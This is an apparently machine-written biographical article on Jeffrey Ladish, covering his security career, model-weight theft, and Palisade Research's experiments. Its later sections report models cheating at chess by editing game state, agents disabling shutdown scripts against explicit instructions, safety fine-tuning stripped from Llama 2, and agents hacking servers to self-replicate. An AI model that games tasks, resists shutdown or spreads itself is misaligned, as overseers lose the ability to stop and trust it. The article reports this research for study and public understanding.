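# Jeffrey Ladish: from information security to founding Palisade Research

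## Career before Palisade: security jobs, biosecurity and Anthropic

Jeffrey Ladish is an American security specialist and the founder and executive director of Palisade Research, a nonprofit that tests how well AI systems can hack and deceive, and whether people can keep them under control. He is now known mostly for two groups of Palisade experiments, which he discussed in *All Compute Is Food*, a May 2026 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. In the first, AI agents interfered with attempts to switch them off. In the second, agents broke into servers and set up working copies of AI systems there without human help. Before Palisade, he was a corporate security engineer, the security chief of a cryptocurrency company, a consultant on biological risks and a member of the early security team at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models.

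Ladish started his career in information security, which is the protection of information and computer systems from unauthorised access, use, disclosure, change or destruction. He and Lennart Heim, who worked on AI governance, took this definition from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology for *Information security considerations for AI and the long term future* (2022), which argues that AI companies need far stronger protection. Ladish has also worked on two possible sources of existential risk, the risk of human extinction or another permanent loss of humanity's prospects. These are advanced AI, which he and Heim thought was the technology most likely to cause extinction, and biotechnology, which they thought was less likely to.

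Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. They are very expensive to produce, but anyone with a copy can run and alter the model. Ladish contrasted weights with the stolen plans for the American F-35 fighter when he spoke to Daniel Filan in *AI Security with Jeffrey Ladish*, an April 2024 episode of the AI safety podcast AXRP. The Chinese hackers who took the plans learned a good deal from them, but building the aircraft also takes manufacturing know-how that no file contains, whereas a thief can use stolen weights almost immediately.

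The order of Ladish's early jobs is fairly clear, mostly from his own summaries. But the only public start or end date for any job he held up to 2022 is his departure from Anthropic that year. A few dated events and publications give rough bounds for the other dates.

### Concur, Reserve and Gordian Research

Ladish studied evolutionary biology at The Evergreen State College in Washington State, according to an undated Stanford University staff page, *Jeffrey Ladish*. But his first jobs were in computer security. The career summary he attached to the 2022 post with Heim begins with his job as a security engineer at Concur Technologies, which makes software for business travel and expenses.

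Ladish described his first security engineering job to Filan without naming the employer, which was presumably Concur. His team scanned the thousands of computers on the company's network with commercial vulnerability scanners, which use a large database of signatures to detect known software flaws. The team then ranked the results and told each engineering team which flaws it most needed to fix. Each flaw already had a patch, but installing patches across a big corporate network is difficult because a new version of one program may break another that depends on the old one.

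Ladish brought up the job because he thought AI would make this bottleneck worse. He expected AI tools to find many more flaws for both attackers and defenders, and defenders would still have to patch them. He thought companies with well-automated updates, such as Google and Apple, would cope, but makers of internet-connected household devices would be slow and suffer for it. He did not claim to know whether attackers or defenders would come out ahead overall.

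After Concur, Ladish worked at Reserve. CoinDesk's speaker biography of its chief executive, *Nevin Freeman*, describes the company's digital currency as designed to hold a stable value. Ladish has said only that he led security efforts there; Stanford University gives his title as chief information security officer. Security matters more than usual in that business because no bank can reverse a fraudulent transfer on a blockchain. Ladish later said this irreversibility helped explain ransomware, in which criminals encrypt a victim's files and sell back access. He told Filan that before cryptocurrency, criminals had no good way to collect large sums across borders and keep them.

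He then founded his own consultancy, Gordian Research, which offered some advice on biosecurity but mainly worked on operational security, the everyday practices that keep an organisation's people, accounts and machines safe. It existed by June 2021, when Wilhite (2021) introduced him as its founder in the podcast episode *Technological Risk & Reward*. In *About*, the biography on his website, Ladish says he has helped "dozens" of technology companies, philanthropic organisations and projects concerned with existential risk, though he names only one client, Anthropic.

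By his description, most of this work consisted of helping organisations start out with secure infrastructure. It probably involved the measures that Ladish and Heim recommended to groups at that stage. They put cheap measures first: current devices and software, end-to-end encryption, and strong multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides the password. They then recommended staff training and background checks, because attackers often find it easier to trick a person than to break into a machine. For example, a help-desk employee who resets a password for the wrong caller can let an attacker past the technical protections.

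### Biosecurity and the pandemic

In the same career summary, Ladish wrote that he had also spent "a couple of years" on existential and catastrophic risks from nuclear weapons and biotechnology. The nuclear work seems to have come first. The earliest entry on his page at the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site about how to do the most good, is an October 2019 essay on American nuclear targeting. Stanford University also lists his research on the history of nuclear arms races and nuclear accidents as earlier work, and adds that he hoped to apply its lessons to biological weapons.

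At Stanford he assisted the group of Megan Palmer, a biosecurity policy specialist, with research on how to manage dual-use technologies, which can serve both good and harmful ends. For example, a method that helps a laboratory study a virus may also help someone make the virus more dangerous. The university lists him as an affiliate in bioengineering and describes him as a consultant on cybersecurity and biosecurity, so he was not on the faculty and apparently not a full-time researcher. He told Filan that the work lasted "a year or two". He was still a Stanford consultant in June 2021, when Wilhite talked with him about assessing the risks of dual-use technologies and about the theory that the Covid-19 virus came from a laboratory.

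Ladish helped organise the Catalyst Biosecurity Summit, a one-day meeting in San Francisco on 22 February 2020, about three weeks before the Bay Area's first stay-at-home orders. *Catalyst*, the call for applications, invited synthetic biologists, policymakers, academics and biohackers, who do biology outside the usual institutions. Participants were to discuss how a society could benefit from biotechnology without endangering itself, and to work together on open problems. A May 2021 retrospective, which appears among Ladish's forum posts under the name Tessa A, puts the size of the summit at 100 people.

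Ladish also helped to organise East Bay Biosecurity, a local network of graduate students, people early in their careers and other interested researchers. Catalyst's contact address belonged to this group. After a break, the group resumed online, meeting one or two evenings a month to discuss current problems and comment on each other's projects. It is now inactive.

His work became more practical during the pandemic. According to Stanford University, he helped develop an exposure notification app, advised local policymakers on testing and contact tracing, and worked with the University of California, San Francisco, on the quality of imported Covid tests. The university does not name the app, but it was probably Covid Watch, whose archived staff list, *Our Team*, includes "Jeffrey Ladish, Security Consultant, Gordian Research" among 20 advisers, alongside the Stanford cryptographer Dan Boneh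 and several professors of medicine and public health.

Covid Watch began as a volunteer organisation. Its app used Bluetooth to detect when two people's phones had been within range of each other for long enough, and if one person later had a confirmed infection, it privately notified the other. Wehealth, which took the project further, describes the purpose as speeding up and supplementing human contact tracing. Doing this without revealing who had met whom was partly a security problem, which suited Ladish's background. Covid Watch listed its engineers separately, so he more likely reviewed and advised than wrote the software. The work on policy and on imported tests is harder to assess, because the university's short biography is the only account of it and gives no results.

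His experience in these years influenced how he later talked about AI. He told Filan that the tools for bioterrorism are already available, and that the main limit is a shortage of capable people who want to kill on a large scale. AI might therefore matter by making many more people capable, perhaps ten times as many, though he offered that as a possibility, not an estimate. He thought hacking was much easier to forecast because ransomware gangs already have a motive and a business, so it is safe to predict that they will use any AI tool that helps them.

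The two men also discussed Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway. Ladish said he would have predicted a much higher death toll, given the cult's money and trained scientists. He contrasted it with the Rajneeshees, a group in Oregon that deliberately made people ill by poisoning salad bars with salmonella. They escaped detection until investigators raided their compound for other reasons. So few groups have tried such attacks that their rarity is weak evidence of how hard they are. Ladish sees the same difficulty in computer security. A company that has never found a government's hackers in its network may have good defences, may have missed them, or may not have been targeted yet.

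### Anthropic

He had met that difficulty in his own work at Anthropic. An engineer who keeps a service running can measure the share of time it is available, and customers complain when it fails, but a security engineer has no such measure. Ladish told Filan that he kept adding protections at the company and asking himself whether they worked. He felt he could judge this for ransomware, since the criminals announce themselves when they demand payment, but not for the best state hackers. He said nobody outside government seemed to have good information about them.

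His start date at Anthropic is uncertain. Wilhite's June 2021 introduction mentions Stanford and Gordian but not Anthropic, which suggests he started later, though as a consultant he could have had several clients at once. In the post with Heim on 2 May 2022, he said he worked on Anthropic's security team and that the company was hiring. He left before the end of that year.

Ladish gave a talk in February 2024 at EA Global, a conference of the effective altruism movement. In the published version, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, he recalled that at the time of the 2022 post, he and Anthropic co-founder Ben Mann were the only members of the company's security team, and both worked on it part time. Ladish was also trying to draw more people into AI security, work he calls field-building. He said the period made him nervous because he thought the field was nowhere near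 ready for attacks by governments.

His biographies describe his job at Anthropic in two ways. The May 2022 post puts him on the security team. So does InfoconDB's *Jeffrey Ladish*, an undated conference biography from his time at the company, which gives his day job as "securing large language models". On his own website, Ladish says he helped build Anthropic's information security programme through his consulting company, Gordian. SCAI's *Jeffrey Ladish*, the Singapore Conference on AI's participant biography for its April 2025 meeting, says the same in almost the same words. It probably draws on his own text and so adds little independent support.

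The two versions are compatible because he worked part-time. A young company that needs only some of a specialist's hours can hire him through his own firm, and a contractor on a team of two is as much a member as the other person. On that reading, "the security team" refers to the people he worked with, and "through Gordian" refers to how Anthropic engaged him. Whether he was ever also an employee is not public. "Helped build" is fair for someone who was there when the programme consisted of two people, as long as it isn't taken to mean that he built the department Anthropic has had since.

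That department grew quickly. In the February 2024 talk, Ladish said it had "a few dozen people", planned to double soon, and was led by Jason Clinton, who had long experience at Google. Two months later he told Filan it had 30 people, up from two when he joined. He had left the company more than a year before, and he noted when he published the talk that his remarks about Anthropic reflected an outsider's understanding, so these numbers are his informed estimates. If they are about right, most of the hiring probably happened after he left.

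## Essays and talks: nuclear war and the theft of AI models

Ladish set out his main arguments about catastrophic risk in three pieces. In the earliest, an essay, he argued that a nuclear war, however terrible, would almost certainly leave survivors. The other two, a 2022 forum post and a 2024 conference talk, are about the danger of a government stealing AI companies' systems, which he thought the companies were badly unprepared for.

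### Nuclear war

In *Nuclear war is unlikely to cause human extinction*, Ladish put the chance that a full-scale nuclear war would kill everyone at under 1%. He meant a war in which major powers such as the United States, Russia and China used their complete arsenals. The copy on his website has no date, but the essay was public by 7 November 2020, when the existential-risk researcher Carl Shulman (2020) replied to it on the Effective Altruism Forum in *Comment on "Nuclear war is unlikely to cause human extinction"*.

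The essay considers blast, radiation and climate change as possible causes of extinction. For blast, Ladish made deliberately pessimistic assumptions. He gave each of the world's roughly 14,000 warheads a yield of one megaton, about ten times his estimate of the average, and assumed that everyone would die within the 155 square kilometres where such a bomb knocks down most houses. The lethal area would total 2.17 million square kilometres, or about 250 New York metropolitan areas, compared with his figure of 10.2 million square kilometres of urban land. He added that nuclear states threaten only a few countries at a time, so Africa, South America and Australia would escape the blasts.

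His figure for urban land is too high because he took 2% of 510 million square kilometres, which he called the Earth's land surface but which is the area of the whole planet. Land covers about 149 million square kilometres, and 2% of that is about 3 million, not much more than the blast area. His conclusion still holds because he was so pessimistic about yields. A 100-kiloton warhead flattens only about a fifth of the area a one-megaton warhead does.

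The same error matters more in his radiation estimate. A one-megaton bomb that explodes at ground level spreads intense fallout over about 8,000 square kilometres, where a few hours of exposure would kill most people without shelter. For 14,000 warheads, that comes to 112 million square kilometres. Ladish thought this was about a fifth of the world's land, but it is about three quarters. However, he had already conceded that fallout could in theory cover every inhabited place, and he dismissed the danger for practical reasons. Wind spreads fallout very unevenly. War plans mostly call for bombs to explode in the air above cities, which causes more blast damage but little fallout. The radiation drops to survivable levels within weeks, and people can build a basic shelter in a day or two with a shovel and some boards.

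Climate was the only mechanism Ladish found remotely plausible. In the theory of nuclear winter, firestorms in burning cities lift soot into the upper atmosphere, where it blocks sunlight for years. Ladish started with the most severe case in a 2007 model by the climate scientist Alan Robock and colleagues, in which 150 million tonnes of soot cool northern summers by 10 to 30°C and the equator by about 5°C. Most people would starve. But he thought that some farming would still be possible near the equator, and that small groups could live on stored food while they found other sources. He also cited Luke Oman, who worked on the model and had put the chance of extinction in that scenario at between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000.

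Ladish also doubted that the cooling would be so severe. Researchers at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, had concluded in 2018 that a regional nuclear war was unlikely to cool the globe, and he found them more convincing than Robock's group. They had not modelled a full-scale war, so he was extrapolating from their results. He called the 2007 model the latest of its kind, although his reading list includes a newer one, which a commenter said gave similar results.

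His last reason for optimism was that military planners know about nuclear winter and can avoid targeting cities. Another commenter doubted that they would, because a government that expects to lose all its own cities may not care much about the climate afterwards, and may think that deterrence depends on threatening the enemy's cities. The doubt seems fair, and Ladish himself noted that American plans apparently still target cities in some circumstances. His figure of under 1% is therefore mostly a judgement about how well people would adapt, supported by one expert's estimate.

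Shulman agreed with him about present arsenals but objected that they can grow. The United States now spends about a thirtieth of its GDP on its military, compared with about a tenth at the Cold War peak. He calculated that if the United States and China both returned to that level and spent half the money on nuclear weapons, each could build more than 20,000 intercontinental missiles. With several warheads on each missile, they could reach millions of warheads in a decade or so. He also expected states in an all-out war to use engineered pandemics and drones, which might kill people who had survived in bunkers. Even so, he told another reader that the chance of nuclear weapons alone directly causing extinction by 2100 was well below 0.1%.

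Ladish accepted the objection and replied that the Cold War peak of more than 70,000 warheads was decent evidence that arsenals might get that large again. In a passage he then added to the essay, he compares that peak with today's 14,000 and warns that extinction may become more likely if states deploy many more warheads or change their designs significantly. The estimate now explicitly covers only arsenals like those of 2020.

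He conceded less to readers who complained that he had left out indirect risks. A war that killed only part of humanity could still cause a collapse from which civilisation never recovered, or leave the survivors less able to cope with the next disaster. Either would be an existential catastrophe, even without immediate extinction. One reader worried that people would conclude nuclear war posed little long-term danger, and another asked him to add "directly" to the title.

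Ladish agreed that nobody had a good idea of the total existential risk, and said he planned to write about combinations of disasters. But he thought survivors would keep the most basic technologies and regain the others fairly quickly. He later declined to make further changes, saying that serious readers could find the objections in the comments. The title is still accurate if "extinction" is read literally, but the essay gives little support for broader reassurance.

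### Why AI projects need protection

In May 2022, while Ladish was at Anthropic, he and Lennart Heim argued in a post that developing artificial general intelligence (AGI) safely would take an extraordinary effort in information security. AGI usually means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people.

Ladish and Heim start from the premise that governments will want the technology. AI was already useful to armed forces, and AI companies were attractive targets for industrial espionage. Governments could also read the same arguments that had convinced Ladish and Heim of AGI's importance. A state that believes AGI will be decisive has a reason to steal it, even if those arguments are wrong. As a precedent, they cited Chinese hackers who targeted more than 100 American drone companies between 2011 and 2013.

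Their next premise is that AI projects are very hard to defend. A large AI project has an enormous attack surface, meaning all the places where an attacker might get in. The paper on GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, had 31 authors, and every developer on such a project has a laptop and some access to the models. The servers run on software such as the Linux kernel, which alone has more than 20 million lines of code. Attackers can also go through the companies that supply chips, cloud computing and software, or trick the staff.

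Ladish and Heim gave examples of both very sophisticated and very simple attacks. The Israeli company NSO Group charged governments millions of dollars for a tool that could take over an iPhone without its owner touching anything. In 2020, attackers who were probably teenagers hijacked the Twitter accounts of Elon Musk and Bill Gates by manipulating a few employees.

The claim that security reduces existential risk depends on what happens after a theft. Ladish and Heim expected thieves to be less careful with dangerous systems than the developers they robbed. They also thought theft would intensify competition, presumably because a developer that can lose its lead overnight has less time to spend on safety. The post gives much less evidence about the effects of theft than for its other two premises.

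One commenter thought espionage was a minor issue because very little of the research that advances AI spreads that way. In 2022 this was a strong objection, since researchers published most of their methods and outsiders had already built open versions of GPT-3. In reply to a similar point, Ladish said that publishing norms were slowly changing but that many laboratories were still publishing irresponsibly. If companies become more secretive, theft becomes a more important way for research to spread. Another reader noted that spying can reduce risk, because a state that knows its rivals are far behind has less reason to cut corners.

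Other readers doubted that any company could keep out the best-resourced states. One thought that treaties or mutual deterrence would have to prevent theft, since a spy on the staff or a compromised supplier might be enough to get past a company's defenses. An engineer who had worked at two large technology companies said real security would require, among other things, hardware and software designed in-house and several people's approval for every change. He thought the cost would slow down careful developers and let careless ones get ahead.

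Ladish answered that people should treat feasibility as an "untested hypothesis". He didn't think an ordinary small or medium-sized company could do it, but he thought it might be possible with extraordinary effort. He wanted to find out early because many plans for making AGI safe would also fail if AGI projects turned out to be impossible to secure.

### The 2024 talk

Two years later Ladish had a much more detailed picture, largely thanks to RAND, an American policy research organisation. Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND had published a short interim report on protecting model weights, based on interviews with experts in government and industry. Their five security levels measure how strong an attacker a developer can withstand. In his February 2024 talk, Ladish explained them roughly like this:

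| Level | Attackers the developer can withstand | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Individuals making random attempts | Basic protections that most companies have |
| SL2 | Most opportunistic criminals | Ransomware and mass phishing |
| SL3 | Fairly well-resourced groups without a government behind them | Lapsus$, which broke into the chip company Nvidia |
| SL4 | Less capable states, or top states with other priorities | A company that is number 400 on China's list of targets |
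| SL5 | The most capable states, even when the company is a priority | What he thought leading AI companies would need |

His "informed guess" was that most AI laboratories were between SL2 and SL3, meaning they could stop most ordinary criminals but an able group like Lapsus$ might still get in. Lapsus$ had taken 71,000 employee usernames and passwords from Nvidia, and it got its first access entirely by tricking people. In April he told Filan that he expected the companies to reach SL3 that year. He couldn't name any organisation, even a defence company or intelligence agency, that was clearly at SL5.

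Top states are hard to stop because they can afford zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws unknown to the software's maker. Ladish estimated that one for Google's Chrome browser might cost a million dollars, and each use risks revealing the flaw to Google, which will then fix it. He concluded that the best state hackers can break into almost anything but have to choose their targets. Hacking a leading AI company is worth the expense, while most people are safe because hacking them isn't.

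As in his time at Anthropic, he had no good way to tell how often state hackers succeeded. He compared leaked lists of US National Security Agency targets with what the victims had disclosed, and found that most of the successful attacks were missing from the public record. He expected that states had already stolen weights or other important secrets from AI companies, but he gave no specific case. His placement of the laboratories on RAND's scale is therefore better supported at the lower levels than at the top.

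The talk also gave more reasons to fear theft than the 2022 post had. Safety training does not protect stolen weights, as Palisade had shown by cheaply removing it from Meta's Llama 2. Ladish thought a government desperate enough to steal a powerful system would probably not follow its developer's slow and expensive safety procedures, and might instead train the model further and race ahead.

For that reason he told Filan that source code was "probably even more important" than weights. A developer might hold back from building a stronger system while it worked on safety, but a thief with the training code could build one anyway. Code is also harder to protect, because many more employees need to read and edit it and the files are small. Weights are so large that a strict limit on the data leaving a building could slow a thief down. But Filan pointed out that a thief with only the code would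 still need a great deal of computing power to train a model, whereas stolen weights are already trained.

Ladish guessed that reaching SL5 would take about a third of an AI company's total budget, though he didn't consider this a well-calibrated estimate. RAND's report suggested that the necessary research might take as long as five years, and he said he didn't know enough to judge that estimate. He still called reaching SL5 one of the most tractable problems in AI safety, because much of the expertise already exists and the rest requires familiar engineering research rather than a new science, which he thought AI alignment might need.

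He thought incentives were the bigger obstacle. He told Filan that OpenAI would still be a very successful company if it lost the weights of GPT-4, so it had a stronger reason to release new products than to pay for SL5. Much of the harm would fall on people outside the company. A company that spent a third of its budget on security would also fall behind rivals that did not, and its star researchers might refuse to move to an isolated, heavily guarded site. The engineer who commented in 2022 had raised much the same problem, and by 2024 Ladish agreed that companies would not solve it by themselves.

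His answer was a partnership between governments and companies, part of it mandatory. Governments have the best attackers, and only attackers that good can test whether a company has reached SL5. They can also vet staff more thoroughly than employment law allows a company to, and they can put armed guards around data centres. But he thought the best defenders worked for technology companies, which also understand AI better and can pay more. Governments have also defended their own systems poorly. In one of his examples, Chinese hackers stole 22 million personnel records from the US government. CIA officers posing as diplomats were missing from the files, which helped China identify them.

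Ladish admitted that he had no clear plan for such a partnership, but mentioned partial nationalisation as one possibility. He also favoured some centralisation, since fewer projects would give attackers fewer weak points, but he was "quite worried" about a government gaining exclusive control of such a powerful technology. He wanted new ways to hold the government accountable but did not describe any.

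### Model security since the talk

The 2024 estimates are now dated, and Anthropic, the company Ladish knew best, has since published details of its defences. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the measures Anthropic introduced in May 2025 with its Claude Opus 4 model. AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3, belongs to a different scale from RAND's. Anthropic sets its safety levels by how dangerous a model's capabilities might be, and each level requires certain protections.

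The ASL-3 security measures include more than 100 new controls. An employee who wants access to the weights needs a physical security key, a stated reason and a second person's approval. Anthropic also began to limit how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights, though it called this control preliminary. Ladish had recommended this kind of control to Filan a year earlier. At the time, 5.2% of Anthropic's employees worked in security or related jobs. That is far below the third of the budget that Ladish thought SL5 would need, though shares of staff and budget aren't directly comparable.

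Anthropic designed these protections to stop criminals, terrorists, corporate spies and less targeted attacks by governments. It excluded from their scope attacks by states that single the company out and by employees with access to the systems that process weights. This level of protection is roughly SL3 on RAND's scale, about where Ladish had expected the companies to be by the end of 2024.

The limits were much the same in February 2026. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) describes a programme that protects weights against most attackers without state backing, but excludes sophisticated insiders and states with new zero-day attacks. The company's explanation for excluding them had changed. In 2025 it had said in its policy that the models covered by ASL-3 would not meaningfully increase these excluded attackers' ability to do harm. In 2026 it said that stopping them would take more investment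 in security than it had yet made. This is close to what Ladish had said in 2024, and it comes from a company with an interest in presenting its defences well.

In October 2026 Anthropic's ordinary business systems proved easier to enter. *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported that AI agents belonging to Cathedral, a security start-up, had got in through third-party software in less than half a day. The agents reached meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and internal messages, according to Crónica Viva's *EEUU* (2026), which summarises a Washington Post article.

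Anthropic told the Post that the intruders had not reached its source code, model weights or users' conversations with Claude. It said it had noticed some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, had blocked the access the same day, and had no evidence that anyone else had used the flaws. It also accused Cathedral of exaggerating the implications for national security.

The intrusion is therefore weak evidence of how well Anthropic protects its weights. But it supports the 2022 post's warning about suppliers, since the agents needed only flaws in other companies' software to get inside. Salaries and private messages could also help a government choose which employees to bribe, threaten or deceive.

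## Palisade Research: founding, colleagues and experiments

Ladish's warning that safety training would not protect stolen weights came from the work that started Palisade. In summer 2023 he mentored Simon Lermen and Pranav Gade at MATS, a fellowship that pairs junior AI safety researchers with senior ones. He told Filan they first planned to work on Alpaca, a Stanford version of Meta's original Llama model that followed instructions and refused some harmful ones. A few weeks later Meta released Llama 2, which had far more work behind its safeguards, and they switched to it.

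They found that anyone with Llama 2's weights could remove its safety fine-tuning, the extra training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, for less than $200. Ladish said most people would have guessed this, but he thought nobody had tested it. He wanted to confirm it and make the point clearly in public.

Filan raised a common objection to results like this one, that a model's willingness to answer a dangerous question matters little if a search engine answers it just as well. Ladish agreed that anyone measuring risk should compare models with search engines. He said the altered Llama 2 would answer anything but wasn't smart enough to be much help. But he complained that such comparisons often ignore what happens if someone eventually builds AGI from openly released models, which he thought was the most important part.

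### The organisation and its money

Palisade was founded in 2023, but the exact date is unclear, and it may not have existed when the summer project began. Impala's *Palisade Research*, a profile on a nonprofit data site, gives 2023 as the founding year, and Palisade filed a tax return for that year. Lucidodata's *Palisade Research*, which summarises the return, shows income of $669,000 and three officers and board members, all unpaid.

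In an early job advertisement for two research engineers in Berkeley, Palisade Research described a team of three: Ladish as executive director, Charlie Rogers-Smith as chief of staff, and Kyle Scott, who handled finances and operations part time. Rogers-Smith had also co-written both papers on Llama 2. Siviq's summary of a later tax return lists Rogers-Smith as a contractor and Ladish as part-time.

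The team has since grown to 18 people, according to Palisade Research's staff page. Dmitrii Volkov, who left a doctorate in cybersecurity to join, leads the research. John Steidley is now chief of staff, and Eli Tyre, who has worked on AI risk since 2015, is head of strategy. Dave Kasten, a former management consultant, joined in 2025 to run the policy work from Washington. Petr Lebedev, previously a writer and director at the YouTube science channel Veritasium, leads science communication.

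Ladish is a listed author of all the main studies in this section except possibly the robot test. CSAuthors, an automated index of computer science papers, lists ten works by him from 2016 to 2025, one of them twice. Five are Palisade research: the two Llama 2 papers, a 2024 paper on hidden backdoors in language models, and the chess and shutdown papers. Two others are broad surveys, one on technical AI governance and one on priorities for safety research. Two are Anthropic papers from 2022 with long author lists, so his own contribution is hard to judge. The earliest is a tutorial on cybersecurity exercises for beginners.

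He is also the last of six authors on the 2026 self-replication paper and the last of three on one of the Llama 2 papers. In this field the last place often goes to the person who supervised the work, which fits his job, so it would be a mistake to credit him personally with the experiments.

Most of Palisade's traceable money came from funders concerned with AI risk. Open Philanthropy, a large American grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, recommended $1.68 million in 2024, according to Longterm Wiki's *Palisade Research — General Support (2024)*. Longterm Wiki's *Palisade Research — General Support (2025)* records two further grants totaling $2.12 million. Impala gives Palisade's total revenue for 2024 as $3.2 million, against an operating budget of $1.5 million.

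Palisade had about seven months of funding left in December 2025, when it published the appeal *Help keep AI under human control*. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which gives away money from the investor Jaan Tallinn, had promised to match donations up to $1,133,000. Palisade wanted the full amount to keep operating through 2026 and hire more researchers and communicators.

Tyre also supports grantmaking at that fund, which is a potential conflict of interest because the fund has to judge his employer against other applicants. Palisade discloses the connection on its staff page but does not say there whether he stays out of decisions about Palisade.

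### From misuse to loss of control

From the beginning, Palisade has worried about loss of control, a state in which people can no longer correct or stop AI systems. The mission statement in its 2023 tax return already mentions the risk of AI permanently disempowering humanity. But the job advertisement put misuse first, and the early projects were mostly about what people could do with AI.

Many of Palisade Research's experiments were capability demonstrations, built to show an audience that an AI system can already do a particular dangerous thing. Palisade's list of its work includes two from July 2024. Ursula was a system that could imitate a named person's voice from public recordings, and FoxVox was a browser extension that rewrote web pages to show how a site could slant what its readers saw.

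Ladish told Filan about another experiment, in which an AI system hired one worker through Taskrabbit, a website for odd jobs, to deliver balloons and a second to deliver greeting cards. He didn't think the experiment made any real danger worse. He expected people to be surprised that it worked, and he hoped that seeing such demonstrations would give them better intuitions than abstract arguments about superintelligence would.

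From 2025 Palisade concentrated on agents, AI systems that carry out a task over many steps by using software tools. Some of this work still measured hacking skill. In November 2025 Palisade reported that GPT-5 had come 25th in an elite hacking competition, ahead of 93% of the human competitors. Palisade had also begun to study what agents do when their task conflicts with what people want. Its stated mission is now to help people and institutions "avoid permanent disempowerment by strategic AI agents".

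AI companies had begun to produce reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. They trained these models with reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and is rewarded for success. Palisade's new work started from a suspicion that this training would make models pursue goals more relentlessly than earlier ones and get around obstacles even when people would rather they didn't.

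### Cheating at chess

To test this, Palisade's researchers told AI agents to win a game against Stockfish, a chess program far too strong for them. In the first results, from February 2025, the reasoning models o1-preview and DeepSeek R1 often tampered with the game without prompting. Some changed the stored position of the pieces or disabled the opponent. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both models of an older type, did so only after the researchers told them that normal play would not work.

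This is specification gaming, which means meeting the literal goal of a task in a way its setter did not intend. Ward (2026) gives the paper's revised figures, from August 2025, in *You cannot allow an AI to break the law*. Ward reports that o1-preview attempted a hack in 36% of 123 runs, and that OpenAI's later model o3 hacked the game in 88% of its runs and never won by playing normally.

The percentages are weak evidence of how often these models would cheat at ordinary work, because an agent that must win an unwinnable game can only fail or cheat, whereas most real tasks have an honest solution. Ward adds that the models did not malfunction, since they pursued the goal they had been given. The difference between models is more informative because they all faced the same hopeless position, and it was in the direction Palisade had predicted.

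The experiment also left open whether a model would hold back if someone clearly told it to. Palisade's next one included such an instruction.

### Resisting shutdown

In May 2025 Palisade announced in a thread on X that reasoning models made by OpenAI sometimes interfered with attempts to switch them off. It called this shutdown resistance, and published a fuller account in July. Ladish explained the set-up to The Cognitive Revolution. Palisade gave an agent a set of maths problems and a tool for running commands on a virtual computer. It warned the agent that the computer might shut down before the agent had finished, and told it to allow this. Sometimes the agent disabled the shutdown script and carried on with the problems.

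Ladish had expected some resistance to shutdown when no instruction forbade it. He was surprised that it continued after an explicit instruction to allow shutdown, even one that made this the first priority. He also said that nobody was in danger of losing control of these systems. The model ran on OpenAI's servers, so the script could end only the agent's session, and either the user or the company could still have cut the model off.

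A larger study, *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models*, which Ladish co-authored, followed in September 2025. *Existential Indifference* (2026), a paper about how language models write about their own ending, reports that Palisade ran more than 100,000 trials on 13 models, and that several of them, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, subverted the shutdown mechanism. The highest rate was 97%, despite explicit instructions not to interfere, but this is not the rate for a typical model or prompt.

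The main dispute has been over why the models did it. Neel Nanda, who leads research on the inner workings of AI models at Google DeepMind, examined the early results with his team. As Ladish tells it, they considered whether the models had a drive to survive or were simply confused by conflicting instructions to finish the problems and to let the machine shut down. To test for confusion, the team wrote prompts that stated very plainly that allowing shutdown took priority.

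Ladish agreed that ambiguous prompts explained part of the behaviour, that the models probably weren't afraid of dying, and that Palisade was partly to blame for announcing its results before publishing a full account. But he thought the two explanations left out the most likely one, a strong drive to complete tasks, which is an expected result of reinforcement learning. He said Palisade had also run Nanda's exact prompts, and that some models sometimes resisted even with the strongest of them.

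Ladish believes the models usually understood the instruction and ignored it, though he said he would love to know if he was wrong. If the prompts were as clear as he says, confusion cannot fully explain the behavior. It is harder to show that a drive to finish tasks explains the rest, because a model that knowingly ignores an instruction may look much like one that misjudged which instruction mattered more.

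In its December 2025 appeal, Palisade admitted that experiments on behaviour mostly produce "existence proofs", which show that a model can act in some way but reveal less about when and why it does. It planned to vary prompts and settings systematically, and to examine the internals of models whose weights are public.

The motive may not matter much to someone who needs to stop an agent, since one that disables its off switch to finish some maths problems is as hard to interrupt as one that wants to live. The motive matters more for predicting what later models will do. Ladish told The Cognitive Revolution that current models did not seem to have a survival drive or to be scheming over the long term, which he called great news. He was more worried that they kept cheating on difficult tasks whose results are hard to check, because good long-term outcomes for humanity are even harder to check.

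In February 2026 Palisade repeated the test with a robot dog. A language model controlled the robot and could see a big red button labelled as its shutdown switch. In some runs the model altered the robot's software so that the button would not work. In simulated trials without the physical robot, explicit instructions to allow shutdown made this less common but did not eliminate it.

Ladish called the robot a demonstration of the earlier finding. In his view, it makes no difference to the model whether its task is to move a robot or solve equations, but people find a machine that won't switch off more "visceral". The robot therefore adds little to the debate with Nanda, although it shows that the behaviour isn't confined to maths problems on a virtual computer.

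### Self-replication

Palisade's May 2026 study, *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), tested whether agents could copy AI systems onto other computers when told to. The results are therefore no evidence that a model would try it unprompted.

Ladish described an experiment on a network of four computers. The researchers put an agent on one and gave it the address of another, but no information about that computer's software or its weaknesses. The agent had to find a flaw, break in, transfer the model's weights and supporting software, and start a copy that could attack the next machine. In earlier studies of self-replication, he said, researchers had usually given the model a login for the second computer. That setup tests whether the model can do a system administrator's job, but not whether it could spread against the owner's wishes.

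The success rates varied widely:

| Model running the attack | Weights it copied | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Qwen's | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4 | Qwen's | 6% |
| GPT-5.4 | Qwen's | 33% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen's | 81% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Its own | 6–19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Its own | 33% |

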